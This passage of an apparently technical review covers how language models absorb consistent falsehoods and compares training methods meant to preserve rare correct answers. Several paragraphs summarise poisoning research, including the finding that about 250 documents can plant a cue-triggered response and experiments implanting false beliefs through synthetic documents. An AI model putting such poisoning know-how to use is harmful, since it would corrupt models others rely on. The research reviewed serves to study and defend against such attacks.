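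Correct solutions in the minority did much worse when the errors all followed a single false rule. The smallest model favoured the correct solution in 28% of comparisons when 40% of the solutions were correct, and in 10% when 20% were. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one possible wrong solution.

Nothing in these problems indicated which rule to use, so the model had to choose between two answers to the same question. In a medical file, by contrast, a note about mirrored organs would indicate which answer is correct.

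### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper claimed that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. It also claimed that models prefer the correct solution less often than chance when errors are coherent, and that models of every size prefer the truth over random errors. The current version withdraws all three claims.

Two experiments had seemed to support the first claim. In one, Krestnikov used up to ten false rules and picked one at random for each problem. With ten rules, the correct solution won 90% of pairwise comparisons, but its share of the total probability was 38.7%, down from 47.9% with a single rule. In the other, the false system contained 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against one wrong solution rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its share against all the wrong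 solutions fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. In both experiments, the apparent preference for correct solutions came from the growing number of possible errors. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the work and doesn't claim to have measured it as a cause.

The system with one stored number is an exception. Its error is a single consistent false rule, yet the correct solution had more than half of the probability at all four model sizes. Krestnikov points out that this error leaves the rest of the derivation correct, but has no measured explanation beyond that. Perhaps a false step is harder to learn when the correct steps around it contradict it. In another test, Krestnikov added checks that depended on the results of the false rule, and the correct solution then won between 60% and 71% of comparisons. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the test used only the pairwise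 measure.

### Errors that a model can predict

In a later experiment, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed the method of choosing among them in the training text. In most versions, the wrong answer was the product of two numbers plus one of ten fixed amounts. The amount could depend on the last digit of one number, which is easy to learn, or on the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder. The table gives the correct answer's share for two of the models, with 474 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

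| How the text chose the wrong answer | 474 million | 3.08 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a calculation the models never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By three last digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| By two last digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| By one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By one rule for all problems | 49.9% | 49.3% |

The correct answer had the largest share when the model couldn't predict the error and the smallest when a single digit revealed it. A score below 50% can mean either that a model has come to prefer the false system or that it has become less sure of the arithmetic. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the pattern selected, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability at 474 million parameters.

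With one exception, training on log loss in these tests did not filter out consistent patterns, whether they were true or false. The fact that a model has learned a consistent pattern is therefore no evidence that the pattern is true. This is a narrow result from a single author, who used artificial errors and small models and trained the larger ones only briefly. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, and the models again failed to favour the original text, but there was no fair way to score random replacements.

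Real text may offer clues that these problems lack. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) study a very small model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear together. Recognising whether a passage is reliable then lowers the model's log loss. This could help a model treat a rare fact in a careful medical journal as true, but it could also lead the model to accept false claims from an unreliable source that reads like a journal.

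### Consistent falsehoods in larger models

Larger models also learn falsehoods from repetition. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight existing models, with up to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After training on 1,000 such statements about each country, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions.

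The models used the false facts much less than they repeated them. In a game, a fixed program picked a capital from eight cards based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Training on false statements increased picks of the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with identical training on true statements. If the same holds for rare truths, a model could correctly state that mirrored organs move appendix pain to the left but still fail to use this when it assesses a patient.

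A model's existing knowledge also affects how well it learns a false claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents that supported one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model often applied the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, held up less well. This resistance gives some protection against absurd claims, but it might also make surprising truths harder to teach.

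### How many examples a rare pattern needs

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed invented biographies into web text to make a corpus of a billion tokens, repeating each biography between 1 and 256 times. A model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% as the number of appearances increased from roughly 10 to 100.

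The average loss hardly reflects such differences. When Lu and Zhang trained a model on biographies alone, switching to less precise 4-bit arithmetic increased the number of appearances it needed to learn a fact by 32%, but raised the loss on test text by only 0.5%. Half of the facts in that text, counted by tokens, had appeared 256 times in training, and the model knew them at either precision.

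*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports slower learning in a model with 360 million parameters. Counting every statement of a fact as an appearance, accuracy on invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) points out that a single pass through a large collection of text may state a well-known fact a thousand times. There is no strict minimum, since the one-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* learned some facts with 1 to 10 mentions and forgot some with more than 1,000.

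A model may fail to learn a fact that appears thousands of times if the rest of the data is large. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, although each appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise only when biographies made up more than 30%.

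Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. The best use of limited capacity is to store whatever reduces the average loss most per unit of space, and a rare fact reduces it very little. If a fact's frequency is below a certain threshold, the model achieves a lower average loss by using all its capacity for web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful parts of the web text, so its threshold is lower.

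This also helps to reconcile the two biography experiments. In the longest run, 3,000 appearances in 512 billion tokens is about six per billion. In Lu and Zhang's mixture, a fact with 100 appearances came up 100 times per billion tokens, and the model had to memorize facts about far fewer people.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to teach a model an unwanted response to a particular cue, while 100 were not. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. This seems to contradict the idea that relative frequency matters.

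The difference probably comes from what the models had to learn. Souly and colleagues taught one response to a distinctive cue, which takes little capacity and conflicts with almost nothing else in the data. Gu and colleagues' models had to store hundreds of thousands of separate facts. A coherent outlier with a clear marker, such as the words "situs inversus", may be more like the single response. If the condition occurs in one patient in 10,000, finding 250 examples would take about 2.5 million ordinary files, but a few hundred case reports would supply them.

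Later training can weaken a pattern that a base model has learned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that small amounts of slanted text shifted the preferences of base models, and that subsequent imitation training removed more of the shift in larger models. This is useful against propaganda, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would remove less of what a model had learned from rare but accurate text.

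### What a single reward leaves out

Agreement among examples shows up only when training combines many of them. A reward is one number for one answer. If a judge gives 0 to both a careless slip and a correct exception that it doesn't recognise, the scores don't show that the exception fits a hundred other patients and the slip fits none. The judge may have learned about such patients in its own training, but that knowledge can reach the language model only by affecting the score.

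A right-or-wrong reward also provides less information than a written answer. If a model gives the correct answer, "lower left", a probability of 2%, a training text that contains those words provides 5.6 bits (−log₂ 0.02). A reward for one sampled answer provides 0.14 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always wrong and gets a reward of 0.

Reinforcement learning still adds up gradients, so agreement among them can help a rare answer that is consistently rewarded and hurt one that is consistently rejected. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects "lower left" for 100 patients with mirrored organs, and each rejection produces a correction of length 1. If the corrections agree perfectly, they add up to a length of 100, while corrections for 100 unrelated slips add up to only 10. By Chatterjee's argument, training would then remove the exception as easily as it learned it, because the examples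 are consistent in both cases, though his experiments did not involve rewards.

Some consensus methods look for agreement. CoRE, for instance, compares the reasoning in several responses to one question. But those responses all come from the same model and concern the same patient, so comparing them can't show whether an unusual answer matches other patients' records.

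## Training methods meant to keep rare valid answers

Reward training can push out a rare correct answer even when it earns full reward, because the model samples common answers more often. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the rewards, the penalty for diverging from the reference model, the preference pairs or the prompts. Most of these methods make answers more varied, but many also rely more heavily on the checker that decides which answers are correct, which is a serious weakness for rare facts.

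### A bonus for unlikely good answers

MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), the method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, pays more for good answers that the reference model seldom gives. It processes each batch of sampled answers as follows:

1. The developer sets the reward that an answer needs in order to count as good.
2. The program finds the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model. This answer is the anchor, z.
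3. Each good answer y gets the reward r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].
4. All other answers keep their original reward.

If the reference model prefers a common good answer to a rare one by 9:1 and β is 0.1, MARA gives the rare answer a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22. At the KL-penalised optimum, this bonus multiplies the rare answer's odds by nine, making the two answers equally likely. The bonus is proportional to β, so this holds for any β above zero. MARA would change nothing in a recipe without a KL penalty, such as Olmo 3's, because the bonus would be zero.

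A small β also makes the incentive weak. At β = 0.001, moving from 9:1 to even odds raises the objective by only 0.0004, about as much as avoiding one wrong answer in 2,700. Training could easily end before achieving a gain that small.

GX-Chen and colleagues tried MARA on the task in which a model has to output 1 or 2. Nearly all the ordinary runs gave only one number, but many MARA runs gave both about equally often and still learned the required format. On creative requests, models trained with MARA gave an average of 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary training. Their answers also scored higher on a reward model that wasn't used in training. However, the answers differed in meaning no more than they did after ordinary training, and less than the starting model's. For a chemical model that designs drug molecules, MARA increased the number of good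 molecules by 4% to 12%.

MARA evens out the probabilities of texts, but the answers those texts give can still have unequal probabilities. If there are 50 ways to word a common diagnosis and five ways to word a rare one, making every text equally likely still leaves the common diagnosis ten times as likely as the rare one.

### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose a correction called inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the share of its group with the same final answer, regardless of wording. Suppose a group of eight contains four copies of a common correct answer, one copy of a rare correct answer and three errors. If each correct answer ordinarily earns 1 point, the common answer earns 4 points in total and the rare one earns 1. After the division, each copy of the common answer earns 1/(4/8) = 2 and the rare answer earns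 1/(1/8) = 8, so both total 8.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the corrected objective has a balance point at which each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, every correct answer is equally likely at that point. But partial credit can shift most of the probability to wrong answers. For example, if two correct answers each get 1, and 50 wrong answers each get 0.1 for good formatting, the correct answers have a combined probability of only 2/(2 + 5), or 29%.

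The method was tested on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles, each with a complete list of valid solutions. In one type of puzzle, the task is to find causal graphs that fit some experimental results. The table shows the share of valid solutions that the trained models found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 32% | 90% |
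| Logical rules for gene interactions | 10% | 61% |

This is the most direct evidence that any of these methods can keep many valid answers, because it comes from counting the answers themselves. The puzzles also suit the method unusually well, since a program can check whether any solution is valid and whether two solutions are the same.

The results on molecules are less convincing. On one task, the standard method found one good molecule in 5,000 attempts and inverse probability scaling found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues ran the same standard method on a task with the same name and quality threshold, and it found 100 good molecules in about 1,430 attempts. On another task with a strict threshold, inverse probability scaling found 1,580 molecules, while the standard method found 418 in this study and 1,614 in GX-Chen and colleagues' study. The settings may have differed, but much of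 the apparent gain could come from a weak baseline.

Frequencies counted in a small group are also imprecise, so Sinha and colleagues set a minimum share to stop the division from producing enormous rewards. With a minimum of 0.2, the model found 44% of causal graphs with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64. Results this erratic would make the method hard to tune. The method also can't reward an answer that is missing from the group.

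### Penalties for dropping an answer

The usual KL penalty barely increases when a model stops giving a rare answer. If the reference model gives that answer 10% of the time and the trained model drops it completely, the KL divergence rises by only log(1/0.9), or 0.105. At β = 0.01, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.001. The divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's answers, would be infinite.

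GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under a penalty in this opposite direction:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers still keep their 9:1 odds. But if a judge scores the common answer 0.1 higher and β is 0.01, the odds become about 108:1, compared with 198,000:1 under the usual penalty.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use this kind of penalty as a form of rehearsal. Before training, the model answers each question eight times. Questions it nearly always gets right go into one set, together with its correct answers, and the rest go into another. The model then trains on the harder set with rewards alone, and on the easier set it trains to keep giving the stored answers. With the opposite direction of KL, the training on the easier set is log loss on the model's own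 earlier answers.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained to write database queries and tested on Bird, which resembles the training data, and Spider, which differs from it. The rehearsal rows in the table use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence.

| Training | Bird: first answer | Bird: pass@16 | Spider: first answer | Spider: pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
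| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Rehearsal of questions with 8 of 8 correct | 61.4% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Rehearsal of all questions | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

Rehearsing only the questions with eight correct answers, just 8% of the data, gave better results than GRPO in every column of the table. Rehearsing all questions kept the most solutions, but the resulting model's first answers on Bird were the worst of any trained model in the table.

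Rehearsal also protected unrelated skills. With several attempts at each problem, the starting model solved an average of 60% of problems on six mathematics tests. After training on database queries, it solved 52% with GRPO and 48% with the usual KL penalty, but 60% or 61% with rehearsal. Li, Zhou and colleagues credit the choice of divergence, but practising stored correct answers may help by itself, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

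The recommended version rehearses only questions the model already answers correctly, which is a drawback for rare valid cases. An exception that the model gets right one time in eight would go into the harder set, where nothing protects the correct answer. Even on an easy question, if an alternative answer has a 10% probability, eight samples would miss it 43% of the time.

### Matching a target distribution

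Training can also aim at a chosen distribution directly. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, aim for the filtered model described earlier, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed. If p(y) is an answer's probability in the filtered model and π(y) is its current probability, its reward is

[p(y)/π(y)]^(1 − α) − 1,

with an upper limit to keep training stable. Here α is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the filtered model gives two correct answers 90% and 10% of the time, but training has moved the model to 98% and 2%:

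| α | Reward for the common answer | Reward for the rare answer | Reward for a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.08 | 4.0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 1.2 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −0.001 | 0.016 | −1 |

When α is low, the model earns a large reward for an answer that has become too rare. When α is near 1, both correct answers earn almost the same reward, and training behaves much like ordinary reinforcement learning.

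Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Models trained with low values of α solved the most problems within 256 attempts, including against the earlier methods they compared. Models trained with high values were the most reliable on a single attempt. A developer therefore has to give up some single-attempt reliability to keep more of the rare proofs. The method also needs an estimate of how often the base model is right on each question, which takes extra sampling and is very uncertain when correct answers are rare.

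*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which avoids that estimate by working inside each group of samples. DMPO gives every response a target share proportional to exp(r/t), where r is the reward and t is a temperature. It computes the model's own shares from the average log probability per token, then adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. If two responses in a group of four earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, a temperature of 1 gives target shares of 37%, 37%, 13% and 13%. The correct responses have equal targets even if one is much less likely at the start. The wrong ones keep a sizeable share, so DMPO relies on the ordinary GRPO loss to remove them.

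The main test used hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored each solution against one from a conventional program. DMPO scored 43.9% on the text version and GRPO 40.1%. On a version with images, they scored 43.1% and 38.4%. Their average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 44.5% and 42.5%. These are useful gains, but the scores measure how good the solutions are and give little indication of how many different ones the model can still find. Li, Li and colleagues even report lower entropy with DMPO than with GRPO, which they interpret as confident reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence that DMPO keeps rare answers.

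### Preference training with a separate weight for variety

Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part is the model's entropy, which rewards variety, and the other is its cross-entropy with the reference model, which rewards text that the reference model finds likely. Ordinary RLHF gives both parts the weight β. Soft preference learning keeps β for the pull towards the reference model and gives the entropy its own weight, T. The best policy becomes

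π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/T) × exp(r(y)/T).

The next table uses β = 0.1. In the first case, 80% of raters prefer a common acceptable answer to a rare acceptable one, and the reference model assigns the common answer nine times as much probability as the rare one. In the second case, 95% of raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and the reference model assigns both the same probability.

| T | Common to rare | Right to wrong |
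| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 9.4 million : 1 | 6 trillion : 1 |
| 0.2 | 3,100 : 1 | 2.5 million : 1 |
| 0.5 | 25 : 1 | 361 : 1 |
| 1 | 5 : 1 | 19 : 1 |

At T = 1, the rare answer comes up 17% of the time, close to the 20% of raters who prefer it, but the wrong answer comes up 5% of the time. At T = 0.5, the rare answer falls to about 4% and the wrong answer to 0.3%, which many developers would probably prefer. Slocum and colleagues also found that intermediate settings worked best, and suggested that noise in the preference data may be one reason.

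In one example, a model trained with DPO wrote stories about a doctor and often gave the doctor the same name. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature to 1.4 produced more names but also strings of nonsense. Soft preference learning with T at twice β gave similar variety with far less damage to the text, because it flattens the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. However, it never changes which answer is most likely, so if ordinary training makes a common error more likely than a rare correct answer, raising T narrows the gap but the error remains more likely.

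DivPO (diverse preference optimisation) changes the pairs used for DPO. As *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it, the preferred answer in each pair is rare and of high quality, and the rejected answer is common and of low quality. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving one good answer six times, a different good answer once and the same error three times. DivPO would train the model to prefer the rare good answer to the error. The common good answer isn't in the pair, so training doesn't directly penalise it.

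In a comparison with Qwen3-8B, DivPO raised the average semantic distance between replies to open-ended requests from 0.13 to 0.27. The method needs both enough samples to find rare answers and a quality score that distinguishes good rare answers from bad ones.

### Annotations and numbered roles

Imitation can reduce variety without any reward, so Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, changed how models learn from examples. They separate what a response is about, z, from the response itself, y:

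P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z),

where x is the prompt. Their aim is to keep R, the spread of subjects learned from ordinary text, and let post-training change only Q, the way the model writes about a subject. Training has three steps:

1. During the first stage of training, each document begins with a short annotation that lists things like its topic, field and main characters.
2. During imitation, each example has an annotation between the prompt and the answer. The loss covers only the answer, so the model gets no direct training on which annotation to choose.
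3. When a user asks something, the model first writes an annotation and then an answer that fits it.

Springer and colleagues measured variety by having models write stories and a judge label each one for eight features, such as setting and main character. Among ordinary models, variety increased with size for base models but decreased with size for post-trained ones. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on annotations closed about 85% of the gap in variety to its base model.

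The effect is large, but the method requires annotated text from the beginning of training, so a developer can't simply add it to a finished model. It also preserves whatever the base model had learned, right or wrong. If the annotation for a medical question gives the wrong side of the body, imitation changes only how the model writes the answer, and the error is likely to remain.

MODA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. Six numbered roles answer each request during training, and every response gets a reward of the form

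quality + gate × distance + penalties,

with adjustable weights on the first two terms. The distance is half of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the response and the most similar response from another role. The gate is 1 if a reward model scores the response above a threshold and 0 otherwise. That threshold comes from the scores of five responses by the starting model, so a response earns nothing for being unusual if it is also poor. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and bad formatting.

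The roles start without personalities but learn to give different answers. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original Qwen3-8B named 18. Semantic distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48 on open-ended requests but barely changed when the task was to propose a future scientific paper. Quality sometimes fell. With reasoning turned on, the quality score on one creative benchmark dropped from 4.9 to 3.4 as semantic distance rose from 0.26 to 0.80.

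A user who wants a single reliable answer can leave out the role, which is a practical advantage over methods that change every reply. But a distance based on embeddings works poorly for facts that differ by one word, so a role's answer of "lower left" would probably get little reward when the others are "lower right".

### When the checker passes a wrong answer

A checker's mistakes matter much more once training favours rare answers. Suppose that a question has a common good answer and a rare good answer, which the reference model gives 72% and 8% of the time. It also gives one particular wrong answer 1% of the time, and the checker wrongly passes that answer. The remaining 19% consists of errors that the checker catches. The formulas for each method then lead to these targets:

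| Target | Common good answer | Rare good answer | Wrong answer that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered model | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Soft preference learning, T = 2β, equal rewards | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| MARA or inverse probability scaling | 33% | 33% | 33% |

MARA and inverse probability scaling triple or quadruple the share of the rare good answer, but they multiply the share of the wrong one by about 33. Neither method can distinguish the two from the reward alone. DMPO also aims for equal shares if all three answers appear in a group. DivPO would favor the wrong answer whenever the model samples it, because it prefers the rarest answer that passes.

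MODA can also reward wrong answers. If a question has only two valid answers, six roles can't all give different valid ones, and a role that finds a wrong answer the gate accepts will get a higher reward than one that repeats a valid answer. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. Two roles chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Great Gatsby*, but another chose *The Night Fire*, a crime novel by Michael Connelly, which is much harder to defend as an answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* recommends leaving out the roles for questions with a single correct answer, which would avoid the problem where it is worst.

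Splitting probability equally among the answers that pass can require a very accurate checker. Suppose a question has two good answers and 100 different wrong ones, and the checker passes two of the wrong ones. An equal split would give those two half of the probability. The filtered model would give them about 0.5% if the 100 wrong answers are equally likely and together make up 20% of the reference model's answers. Even if each wrong answer had only a 0.1% chance of passing, at least one would pass on about one question in ten, and an equal split would give a single wrong answer that passed a third of the probability. Training reaches these targets only if the model samples the wrong answers that pass, but a method that keeps the model exploring makes that more likely.

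Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that more variety can preserve bad outputs if the reward fails to penalise them. Proofs in Lean largely avoid this risk because the computer checks every step, but a language model that judges medical answers can miss errors.

The opposite mistake, in which the checker rejects a rare valid answer, is just as damaging. MARA then leaves the answer's reward unchanged, and inverse probability scaling divides a reward of zero, which stays zero. Both methods help only if the checker accepts the answer as correct.

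A lenient checker can occasionally help. Suppose it accepts both "lower right" and "lower left" as the place where a patient with mirrored organs feels appendix pain, and the reference model gives the correct answer, "lower left", only 2% of the time. A model trained to give both accepted answers equally often would be right 50% of the time, though that is still too unreliable for a diagnosis.

### Results on factual tests

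Most of the experiments used creative writing, mathematics, molecules or computer code. The evaluation in *Forty Shades of Blue* also includes factual questions, each of which the models answered once, without a role. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Test | Starting model | After DivPO | After MODA |
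| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA, no reasoning | 22% | 38% | 58% |
| TruthfulQA, with reasoning | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| MMLU, no reasoning | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| GPQA, no reasoning | 41% | 40% | 52% |
| GPQA, with reasoning | 43% | 44% | 51% |

MODA did little or no harm to factual accuracy here, and DivPO's results were mixed. The large gains on TruthfulQA without reasoning are hard to interpret because the starting model scored only 22%, which is suspiciously low for a model that scores 65% with reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from answering in the expected format.

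Results also varied between models. On TruthfulQA, MODA raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 53% to 55% but lowered GLM-4-9B's from 45% to 35%. GLM's score on MMLU rose from 35% to 83%, which again looks more like a change in format than new knowledge.

These tests don't sort questions by how often a fact appears in ordinary text, so a stable average could hide losses or gains in knowledge of rare facts. They also leave out the roles that produce MODA's unusual answers. The scores therefore show that a model can learn to vary its replies and still answer standard questions about as well as before, but not whether the extra replies are true.
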